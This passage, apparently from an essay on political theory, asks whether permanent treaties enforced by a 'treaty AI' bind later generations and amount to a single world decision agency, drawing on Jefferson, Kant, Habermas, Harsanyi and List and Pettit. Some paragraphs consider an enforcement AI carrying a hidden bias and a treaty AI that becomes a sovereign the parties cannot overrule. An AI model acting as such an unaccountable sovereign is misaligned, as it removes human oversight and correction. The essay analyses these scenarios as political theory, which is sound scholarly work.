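Thomas Jefferson raised a similar objection on behalf of later generations. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the earth but must not burden those who follow. He thought generations stood in the same relation to each other as independent nations. On this view, people born after a treaty takes effect are like a state that never joined it, and their ancestors' consent does not bind them.

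Using French mortality tables, Jefferson calculated that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire by then. Enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right". An irrevocable treaty would not include even a power of repeal, which Jefferson thought was not enough because factions and bribery can prevent a majority from using it.

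Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead also leave improvements, and that the living owe something for them. A generation may reasonably borrow for a war that benefits its descendants. He also warned that property would lose value as each expiry date approached, and argued that people tacitly accept a law when they leave it in force. This last argument fails for a treaty that people have no power to end.

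Madison's other arguments are stronger when a treaty prevents a war. In the earlier example of a rising state, a rival with a discount factor of 0.95 would prefer peace to fighting only if the treaty lasted at least 29 years. Jefferson's 19-year limit would be long enough only if the rival's discount factor were about 0.92 or lower. His rule could therefore lead to a war that killed some of the people the rule was meant to protect, or people who would have become their parents.

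AI could also change Jefferson's calculation. If the number of agents doubled every year and none stopped running, those created after the signing would make up half the total within a year. If these agents counted as citizens, the treaty would last about one year by Jefferson's reasoning.

### Cooperation among members who keep changing

Whether later generations should be bound is a separate question from whether they would comply. In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that cooperation can survive even if every player eventually leaves the game. His theorem covers nearly the same outcomes as the ordinary folk theorem, as long as players live long enough, overlap for long enough, and care enough about the future.

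Suppose each of the ten players in the ten-state game is now a leader who serves ten periods and cares only about those periods. If all ten left office together, cooperation would unravel as it does under a treaty with a known final year. But if one leader is replaced each period, the others can let the departing leader breach the treaty as a kind of pension. That leader gets 9, and the nine who comply get 5 each.

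A leader with two periods left can get 5 now and 9 in the last period by complying. Breaching would bring 8 now, but 0 afterwards if the others then abandoned the treaty. Complying is better if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3, and a δ of 3/8 is enough for leaders at every stage of their term. The average payoff is 5.4 per period instead of 6. If leaders served 100 periods, with one departing every ten, the average would be 5.94.

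The newcomers never promised anything, but they comply because those already in office will treat them well if they do, and because they can expect the same pension. To know whom to punish, they also need to know what happened before they arrived, and perfect verification would give them a reliable record of it.

AI agents might not overlap in this way. A developer can replace every copy of a model on the same day, so agents that cared only about their own period of operation would reach their last period together. States could stagger the replacements, or train the agents to care about their state's future instead of their own.

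## Is the result Kant's federation of states or a world republic?

A treaty that outlasts its signatories begins to resemble a constitution. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant considered what kind of constitution states could share. He wrote the work in the form of a peace treaty, with six preliminary articles and three definitive ones.

Under Kant's first preliminary article, a peace settlement is invalid if it secretly reserves a reason for a future war. Kant thought such a settlement would be only a ceasefire, because a real peace cancels every existing cause of war, including old claims that the parties have forgotten but someone might later find in an archive.

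An irrevocable treaty can prevent wars without removing their causes. Perfect verification reveals breaches but not intentions, so a government could sign while privately keeping its claim to a neighbour's province. The claim might be harmless if the government could never act on it. A reservation hidden in the enforcement system, such as a bias in the treaty AI, would be more dangerous.

The first definitive article requires every state to have a republican constitution. By this Kant meant a representative government whose executive is separate from its legislature, unlike a despotism, where the ruler carries out laws he made himself. Kant expected republics to avoid war because the citizens who had to approve it would also have to fight and pay for it, whereas a monarch could start a war without giving up his banquets or hunts.

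The second article bases international law on a federation of free states. The third gives strangers a right to visit other countries without meeting hostility. A host may turn a visitor away unless this would cause the visitor's death. Visitors have no right to settle, and Kant condemned the European powers for treating visits as opportunities for conquest.

### The federation and the world republic

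Kant compared independent states to people living without a government, as did Hobbes, who thought agreements worthless without a power to enforce them. Kant considered such states in a state of war even when nobody was fighting, because each remained a threat to the others. People escape this condition by accepting common laws that somebody can enforce.

Kant proposed a "pacific federation" of states, which would try to end all wars rather than just one. It would protect each member's freedom without subjecting members to public laws or coercion. It could begin with one powerful republic and grow as other states joined.

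A page later, however, he wrote that reason offers states only one way out of their lawless condition, which is to accept binding public laws and form a state made up of states that would eventually include every people on Earth. He called this world republic the positive idea. He added that since states do not want it, only a "negative surrogate", the expanding federation, can hold back war, and war might still break out at any time.

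Kant also warned against one power absorbing all the others. Its laws would lose force as its territory grew, and it would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even with the risk of war. Differences in language and religion keep peoples apart and often give them pretexts to fight, but he hoped that as cultures developed, peoples would agree on principles and keep the peace while still competing.

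### Why Kant settled for the federation

On the usual reading, Kant gave up the world republic because states would not accept it. Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, explains why many critics find this inconsistent. Kant had attacked the excuse that something may be right in theory but useless in practice, and here he seems to use it himself.

Kleingeld argues that Kant kept the world republic as the goal and objected only to forcing states into it. People without a government have no legal order to lose, so Kant thought even a despotic state improved their condition. But states already have legal orders, and if strong states could compel weak ones to join, the strong would write the laws and might abolish republican institutions elsewhere. Even people who hate their own dictator may not want a constitution that foreigners impose on them.

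On her reading, the federation prepares the way for the republic. It gives states a permanent place to settle disputes, so they fight less and can spend more on education and political reform. Eventually they may agree on enough principles to choose a world federation that can enforce its laws. Kant once expected this to take thousands of years. He later doubted that anyone could govern a state as large as the world, but still thought states had a duty to move towards one.

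Kant's text supports this reading well, because he says that states have "outgrown" coercion by others now that they have their own legal constitutions. Other scholars disagree about how his view developed and where it ended. Kleingeld thinks he supported a coercive federation in 1784 and later changed his mind, while Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, reads the earlier text as describing a voluntary one. *In Defense of Kant's League of States* (2011) argues that states can achieve just relations within the federation itself.

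The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that a federation without coercion could last. In *Kant's Idea of Perpetual Peace* (1995), he argued that a federation cannot consistently be permanent and leave its members sovereign, and that it must be able to threaten governments with sanctions. *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance?* (2006) adds that members of Kant's federation could withdraw at any time. The failures of collective security in Ethiopia and Syria support his concern, although a power to impose sanctions did not save Ethiopia.

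The Prussian writer Friedrich Gentz had raised a similar objection in 1800. Kleingeld reports his argument that states honour a free treaty only while none of them has both the will and the power to break it, and that there would then be peace without the treaty. The ten-state game shows a gap in this argument. Patient states may settle into either compliance or breach. A treaty can lead them to expect compliance, so that no state wants to breach even though every state could. Gentz's objection is stronger when a breach can be decisive.

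Kleingeld also replies that a federation can help without coercion. Its critics should count the disputes its mediators settled before anyone fought, not only the wars it failed to stop.

Coercion has its own dangers. *Kant and Habermas on International Law* objects that Habermas's proposed world order would favour powerful states over weak ones. This order would also need a global police force with a duty to intervene against serious human rights violations everywhere, which may conflict with each person's innate right to freedom. Habermas later came to think that international law could develop towards a constitution for world society without creating a world state.

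### A republic's coercion without its legislature

The irrevocable treaty combines features of both of Kant's models.

| | Kant's federation | World republic | Irrevocable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | None | A common authority enforces public laws | The parties or a treaty AI impose penalties |
| Withdrawal | At any time | None | None |
| Common legislation | None | Representatives make and repeal laws | The founders fix the terms, and later changes are limited or impossible |
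| Members' own constitutions | Should be republican | Republican | Any that the terms allow |

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant contrasted a congress that states could dissolve whenever they liked with the American union, which he thought indissoluble because it rested on a constitution. The irrevocable treaty resembles the American union in that it cannot be dissolved, and it coerces its members as a republic would, but it has no legislature.

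The treaty also doesn't restrict how its members govern themselves unless the founders add such terms, so ten dictators could sign it and keep it. Kant wanted states to be republics partly because citizens would restrain their governments from going to war, and perfect enforcement would make that restraint less necessary. But a dictator who signed would permanently bind people he had never represented.

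Such a treaty might protect dictators from their own people. Habermas notes that a permanent congress of states did appear two decades after Kant's essay, as the counter-revolutionary Holy Alliance. Its leading members, Russia, Austria and Prussia, claimed a right to reverse revolutions in other countries, and in 1821 Austrian troops restored absolute monarchy in Naples. Kant's fifth preliminary article forbids this kind of interference. An irrevocable treaty would make such interference permanent if it guaranteed every existing government against revolution, but not if it banned only one weapon.

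Whether the treaty is better than Kant's federation or a world republic depends on what goes wrong. A federation of the ten states might collapse after one breach, whereas a republic or an irrevocable treaty could enforce compliance. A majority could use a world legislature to exploit the other states, but no majority could vote to change a treaty with fixed terms.

If the banned pollutant turned out to be harmless, though, members of a federation could leave and a republic could repeal the ban, while parties to a treaty with fixed terms would remain bound by it. The treaty is therefore easiest to defend when it narrowly bans something whose harm is well established.

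Under Kant's definition, a treaty AI is despotic if it interprets vague clauses at its own discretion, because it then makes law as well as enforcing it. An AI that applies precise rules carries out laws that others made, so it is not despotic in this sense, although later generations have no representatives who can change those laws. Habermas argues that only a fair process involving everyone potentially affected can keep laws imposed from above from becoming despotic. The founders might hold such a process once, but people born later could not take part.

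Machines could also make despotism last longer. Kant expected a universal monarchy to weaken as it grew because its laws would lose their force. A treaty AI that enforced its terms equally well everywhere would not have this weakness, so people living under bad terms could not count on a collapse to free them.

### May one age bind the next?

In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant argued that if a group of clergy swore to keep an unalterable creed and impose it on the people for ever, their contract would be void even if parliaments and solemn peace treaties confirmed it. He held that no age may prevent the next from extending its knowledge and correcting its errors, because human nature is meant to progress. Jefferson later objected to permanent laws for a different reason, that the earth belongs to the living.

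Kant's test was whether a people could impose such a law on itself. He thought it could do so for a short, fixed time while it looked for something better, as long as people remained free to criticise the arrangement in print.

When Kant mentioned peace treaties, he meant ones that would merely confirm a creed, so the mention does not show that he opposed all permanent treaties. A treaty against a pollutant would restrict what states do without requiring anyone to believe in it, and scientists could still study the pollutant and publish evidence that the ban was a mistake. Kant accepted similar limits within a state, where a citizen must pay a tax but may argue publicly that it is unjust.

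However, Kant expected public argument to lead eventually to reform. A treaty that is irrevocable in the strong sense would prevent that reform, so later generations might discover a mistake and still have to live with it. His argument therefore extends beyond creeds to any permanent rule that new knowledge might show to be wrong.

Kant's condition that restrictions be temporary applies most directly to treaties that restrict research. MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence might satisfy this condition, because its halt on research is meant to end. A permanent ban on the same research probably would not.

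The argument is weakest against a treaty that prevents a catastrophe, because people have to survive to learn anything. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant warned that a war of extermination could bring lasting peace only "over the great graveyard of humanity". He wanted states to ban such a war, and the methods that lead to it, under all circumstances. He therefore accepted at least some permanent prohibitions, and a treaty against weapons that could destroy humanity might be among them.

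### A world state or mutual restraint

The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks that states will go beyond a federation and form a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) guesses that one will appear within 100 to 200 years. In his account, people and groups struggle to make others recognise them as equals, while competition between states makes weapons and wars more destructive. These pressures push the world through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state.

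Unlike Kant, Wendt expects states to develop a shared identity. He also argues that Kant rejected a world state partly because the technology of the time made one impossible. An irrevocable treaty might give Wendt's world state its monopoly on force early, but force alone would not make it legitimate. People who had no say in the terms might obey the treaty AI without accepting its authority.

Shannon (2005) objects in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that little in human affairs is inevitable, because people can choose differently. Wendt accepts that choices affect how and how quickly states unite, but not whether they eventually do. *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, an article on E-International Relations, challenges this kind of theory more directly. If early events can keep institutions on one path, they need not all develop toward the same end. An irrevocable treaty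 would be an extreme case, since it could keep the world divided into separate states long after the pressures Wendt describes would otherwise have united them.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that people are insecure when either their neighbours or their rulers are unrestrained. His alternative to both anarchy and rule from above is negarchy, in which the members of a political order restrain one another and any central authority they create. His main example is the American union before the Civil War. Its constitution divided power, the federal army was small, and the states kept their own militias. He thought nuclear weapons made similar restraints necessary worldwide, and saw arms control as one way to create them.

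A treaty that the parties enforced together would fit Deudney's idea better than either of Kant's models. If a treaty AI had enough force to defeat all the parties and nobody could restrain it, the result would be the kind of hierarchy Deudney wanted to avoid.

The American example also shows how mutual restraint can fail. The states' own militias helped the South fight its war of secession. Before the war, the union had spent more than seventy years protecting the southern states' power to enslave people. A treaty that restrained only what states did to one another could leave similar abuse in place within their borders.

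## When does the treaty amount to a single decision agency?

Bostrom's two powers and his condition on self-enforcing codes suggest three tests for a treaty: whether it controls major features of its domain (scope), is protected against threats from members or outsiders (protection), and produces coordinated, goal-directed behaviour when something new happens (response).

A treaty can pass the scope and protection tests and still fail the response test. Suppose ten states divide the solar system, and a treaty AI stops every attempt to move the borders or to build an army that could move them. Astronomers then find an asteroid on course for Earth. Deflecting it would cost 30 and save each state 10, for a net gain of 70 across all ten. But no state gains by paying alone, and the treaty doesn't assign the job to anyone, so the states would have to negotiate just as they would without the treaty.

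The tests overlap because a new danger might threaten the treaty itself. A treaty that cannot respond to new dangers can pass the protection test only against threats its founders foresaw.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton starts from a decision-making agency, and he describes the ability to solve global coordination problems as the one essential property that all singletons share. A treaty that solved one problem at its signing and can solve no others has little of that ability. This weighs against the argument that, because Bostrom requires goal-directed behaviour only of codes, a treaty that controls territory and cannot be overthrown already qualifies as one.

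### When many parties choose as one agent would

Economists often model an agent as maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives conditions under which a group's choices take this form.

Each party and the joint policy must satisfy four axioms. They must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness) and rank them consistently (transitivity). Adding the same chance of some third prospect to both must not change which is better (independence), and no outcome may be infinitely better or worse than another (continuity). All must also use the same probabilities, and the policy must follow the parties' unanimous preferences. It then maximises

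w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each u is a party's utility and each w is a fixed weight.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two states that needs little mathematics. Each state's utility is measured from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. The joint value is 0 when both states get their worst outcome, 1 when both get their best, w when the first gets its best and the second its worst, and v in the opposite case.

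Now take an outcome that gives the first state a and the second b, and call its joint value x. Compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives the states a and b, and tails gives both their worst.
- Heads gives the first state a and the second its worst, while tails gives the first its worst and the second b.

Each state faces the same chances in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them, and the joint policy must be indifferent too. One toss is worth x/2. The other is worth (wa + vb)/2, because the policy follows one state's preferences whenever the other is unaffected. So x = wa + vb.

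This proof assumes that any outcome for one state can occur together with any outcome for the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's original result holds without that assumption, but then several sets of weights may fit the same policy.

The weights show whom a treaty favours. In the ten-state game, full compliance maximises the weighted sum when all the weights are equal. A treaty that exempts one state maximises it only if that state's payoff counts at least three times as much as each of the others'. The theorem does not determine which weights are right, so the parties still have to choose the terms.

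### What fails without each assumption

A government that judges every option by its worst possible result violates the axioms, so it has no utility function of the required kind to include in the weighted sum.

The joint policy may also violate completeness or independence. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allow both the parties and the policy to leave some options unranked. A set of weighted sums then replaces the single sum. Danan describes how a policy can use this set if it gives up either axiom. Without completeness, it prefers a change only when all the sums favour it. Without independence, it can always decide, because it judges each option by the sum least favourable to that option.

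For example, suppose the first state's weight can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the second state has the rest. A change that gives the first state 1 and takes 1.2 from the second is worth between −0.32 and 0.12, so the policy without completeness ranks it neither above nor below making no change.

Some philosophers and economists reject independence because they think it can conflict with fairness. If two states have equal claims to an exemption, independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to one of them. A treaty that ranked the coin toss higher would violate the axiom, though few people would call that ranking confused.

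A policy that ignores unanimous preferences can still be a single agent, but its goals are no longer a combination of the parties' goals. A treaty AI that pursued its own purpose would be an example. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a policy that nearly respects unanimity still nearly maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Harsanyi's 1955 condition covered only cases where all parties are indifferent, so it does not guarantee that the weights are positive. A policy that gave a party negative weight would work against that party.

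Shared beliefs are probably the hardest condition for rival states to meet. Suppose two powers each value winning a race for dominance at 10, losing it at 0 and a peaceful division at 6. If each puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent, each expects 8 from the race, so both prefer it. The two chances cannot add up to 160 per cent, so at least one power is mistaken. Under a policy that weights both powers equally and uses a single set of probabilities, the race would score 5 and the division 6, so the policy would select the division although both powers prefer the race.

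Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid this conflict by changing the unanimity condition, so that the policy need not follow a unanimous preference that rests on contradictory beliefs. The policy's utilities and beliefs are then both weighted combinations of the parties'. Another solution is to let the weights shift as events show whose beliefs were more accurate. The conflict remains even if the parties can leave some choices undecided. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds it more severe than expected for a broad class of preferences that allow this.

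States may agree about the odds but differ in patience. Suppose two states start with equal weights and have annual discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. For benefits five years away, their weights become 0.9⁵ and 0.5⁵, so the patient state has about 95 per cent of the influence. A policy that returned to equal weights every year would keep reversing its earlier plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) addresses this problem. As its title indicates, a consistent policy must value outcomes partly by what happened earlier. In this example, it must track how long ago the treaty began.

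The most serious problem with using Harsanyi's theorem to show that a treaty is an agent is that the theorem assumes the joint policy already chooses as an agent would. It shows that such a policy, if it also respects unanimity, must maximize a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Fitting a weighted sum does not show that a treaty is an agent either, since a treaty that never responds to anything may fit one only because it never faces a choice.

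### A treaty that changes only when everyone agrees

When every party has a veto, the treaty's joint preferences are usually incomplete. If the parties disagree about whether to switch from one option to another, the current option stays in place. For example, two states that jointly fund a defence against asteroids might disagree about interceptors because the second state worries that they could also destroy its satellites.

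| What the states fund | Value to the first state | Value to the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Old telescopes | 1 | 2 |
| New telescopes | 2 | 3 |
| Interceptors | 3 | 1 |

Both states would replace old telescopes with new ones. But the second state would veto a switch from either kind of telescope to interceptors, and the first would veto a switch back. No utility function fits this pattern. If refusing to switch in either direction meant that two options had equal utility, interceptors would have the same utility as both old and new telescopes, which is impossible because new telescopes have higher utility than old ones.

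In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that there is nothing inherently wrong with incomplete preferences. If each member of a committee vetoes any change that would make it worse off, no series of changes can leave the whole committee worse off. He also argued that such a committee can reproduce any incomplete preferences that contain no cycles. By this argument, a group can avoid wasting resources without becoming a single utility maximiser.

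Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, written with a colleague, argues that all the members can gain by giving up some vetoes in advance. In the asteroid example, suppose the states have a 30 per cent chance of starting with old telescopes, a 20 per cent chance of starting with new ones and a 50 per cent chance of starting with interceptors. They will then have one chance to replace old telescopes with interceptors, or interceptors with new telescopes. If both states keep their vetoes, the first expects 2.2 and the second 1.7.

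Before the states know where they will start, the second could promise never to veto the switch from old telescopes to interceptors. In return, the first would accept a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of removing its veto over replacing interceptors with new telescopes. The chance of ending up with interceptors would stay at 50 per cent, but the 30 per cent chance of keeping old telescopes would become an extra 30 per cent chance of getting new ones. The first state's expected payoff would then be 2.5 and the second's 2.0.

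After the lottery, a utility function can describe the treaty's choices. If the first state lost its veto, new telescopes rank first, then interceptors, then old telescopes. If it kept its veto, new telescopes and interceptors tie, and old telescopes come last. In this simple model, agents that can bind themselves have a reason to become one agent.

An irrevocable treaty makes this bargain more credible, because neither state can later take back its veto. But if the treaty is irrevocable in the strong sense, the states must bargain before they sign, and any veto they have not traded away by then becomes permanent. They must also be able to describe the options, so they could not complete their preferences about inventions nobody has imagined. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that states with different beliefs about future opportunities might find no lottery that both would accept, although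 bets or insurance might help. It presents its argument as a sketch rather than a rigorous proof.

Something can be one agent even if its preferences are incomplete. A woman who cannot decide between staying in Lisbon and moving to Oslo, and would not move even for a slightly higher salary, is still one person. She can also avoid foolish choices without ranking every option, for instance by never accepting a job worse than one she has already turned down.

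A treaty that requires unanimity may get stuck more often than a single decision-maker. If each of ten states had an independent 90 per cent chance of favouring a proposal, all ten would favour it about 35 per cent of the time. With 190 states, the chance would be about two in a billion. Real governments influence one another and trade favours, so they would agree more often than this. Still, if nearly all the world's states joined such a treaty, they would seldom be able to act on issues that divided them, even if their joint decisions never contradicted one another.

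### Three states and two premises

An agent also needs consistent judgements about the world. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group can be an agent in its own right, but it must form beliefs and goals and act on them, as an individual does. They showed that majority voting alone cannot guarantee consistent judgements, even when each member's own judgements are consistent. This problem is called the discursive dilemma.

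Suppose a treaty bans a new chemical if and only if the chemical does serious damage and counts as a "similar substance" under its text. Three states vote.

| | Does it do serious damage? | Is it a similar substance? | Should the treaty ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State B | Yes | No | No |
| State C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each state's answers are consistent, but majority votes accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Perfect verification would not prevent this, because the states agree on who released the chemical but disagree about how to judge it and how to read the text.

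List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty goes beyond this example. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of views, treat all voters alike, decide each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone, and always reach complete and consistent judgements. To be a coherent agent, a group must relax at least one of these requirements.

The states could vote only on the premises, and the treaty would derive the conclusion from the results. It would then ban the chemical, although two of the three states oppose the ban. List and Pettit took such cases as evidence that a group agent's judgements can be partly independent of its members' judgements on the same question. If the states voted only on the conclusion, the treaty would allow the chemical, but the states would have no agreed reason to apply to the next case. A state could also manipulate a vote on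 premises. For example, State B could prevent the ban by falsely denying that the chemical does serious damage.

A higher threshold can prevent contradictions, but it can also leave more questions undecided. Suppose ten states vote on both premises and the conclusion, and a judgement needs seven votes to pass. At most three states can oppose any judgement that passes. If the treaty accepted both premises and rejected the ban, at most nine states could have opposed at least one of these judgements, so at least one state would have accepted all three and contradicted itself. This cannot happen because every state is consistent. However, neither side may get seven votes on some questions.

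### Verdicts on four designs

If inspectors detect every breach, enforcement works, and nobody can leave, the four designs differ in how much they control and who can decide new cases.

| Design | Scope | Protection | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on one weapon | Fails | Passes only for the ban | Fails | Not a singleton |
| Fixed division of all resources | Passes | Passes against foreseen threats | Fails | Not a singleton under the response test |
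| Majority amendment on any subject | Passes | Passes if the parties can contain outsiders | Passes if they can reach consistent decisions | A singleton |
| Treaty AI with broad standards | Passes if the standards cover enough | Passes if it can overpower any challenger | Passes | A singleton, with the AI making the decisions |

Under a ban on one weapon, governments could still fight each other with other weapons, and nobody would have the power to stop them.

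A critic might agree that a treaty banning nerve gas is not a single decision agency but argue that one banning superintelligence is. If superintelligence is the only way for one power to dominate the rest, the ban prevents that kind of singleton from forming. But a treaty can stop any one power from ruling the world without ruling it. The critic's case is stronger if the ban requires control over most of the world's computing, because its enforcers could then influence far more than the banned research.

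A fixed division of resources is the hardest design to classify. It controls territory, and it could prevent the wasteful race to colonise space that Bostrom lists among the coordination problems a singleton could solve. It might also look like the policy of a single agent, since an agent that weighted two powers equally would give each of them 5,000 of the 10,000 units if both valued resources logarithmically.

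A fixed treaty and an agent that maximises the same sum can produce different outcomes when circumstances change. Suppose an unforeseen disaster destroys 4,000 of the second power's units. The agent would redistribute the remaining 6,000 so that each power had 3,000, whereas the treaty leaves the first with 5,000 and the second with 1,000. If the powers had thought of this risk and considered themselves equally exposed to it, both would have agreed in advance to share the loss.

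The two powers seem better described as two agencies with a permanent border than as a singleton, because the founders no longer act together and the enforcement machines only keep others from undoing what the founders did. The powers' different ways of life do not rule out a singleton, since Bostrom allows that a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of societies. A defender of the singleton label could reply that the division expresses one collective decision, which remains in force, and that an agency can exist even if it has finished deciding.

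A treaty that lets a majority decide any question can respond to the asteroid by taxing its members and paying for the deflection. States that voted against the tax would still have to pay. The treaty is therefore in effect a world legislature, even if it has no president or capital.

The main dispute is about coherence. Suppose a third state joins the asteroid project and ranks old telescopes first, then interceptors, then new telescopes, perhaps because its factories make parts for the old ones. Majorities now prefer interceptors to new telescopes, new telescopes to old ones, and old telescopes to interceptors. Three votes could bring the states back to where they started, after they had paid for three changes.

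National parliaments can face the same cycles, which they limit through parties, committees and rules about which proposals come to a vote. People still treat France as a single agent when its parliament reverses a decision. A treaty with similar rules should also be treated as a single agent, although the power to set the order of votes would then matter a great deal. A treaty whose majorities kept reversing one another would be closer to a place where states fight over policy than to an agent.

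The clearest singleton is a treaty AI that applies standards such as "prevent serious threats to the parties" across most areas of life. It could order the asteroid deflected without waiting for a vote. If the parties cannot overrule it, it is also a sovereign. But if its standards concern only the atmosphere, it fails the scope test, much as a ban on one weapon does.

An AI that chooses its own cases and carries out its own rulings has the powers of a government, even if the treaty describes it as only interpreting what the parties agreed. The International Court of Justice also applies broad phrases to new cases, but it lacks those powers because it decides disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction and has no troops to enforce its rulings.

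The AI might also not be fully unified. If it consisted of ten national interpreters voting by majority, they could accept both premises of an argument and reject its conclusion, as the three states did. They would need a procedure for resolving such contradictions before they could act as one agent.
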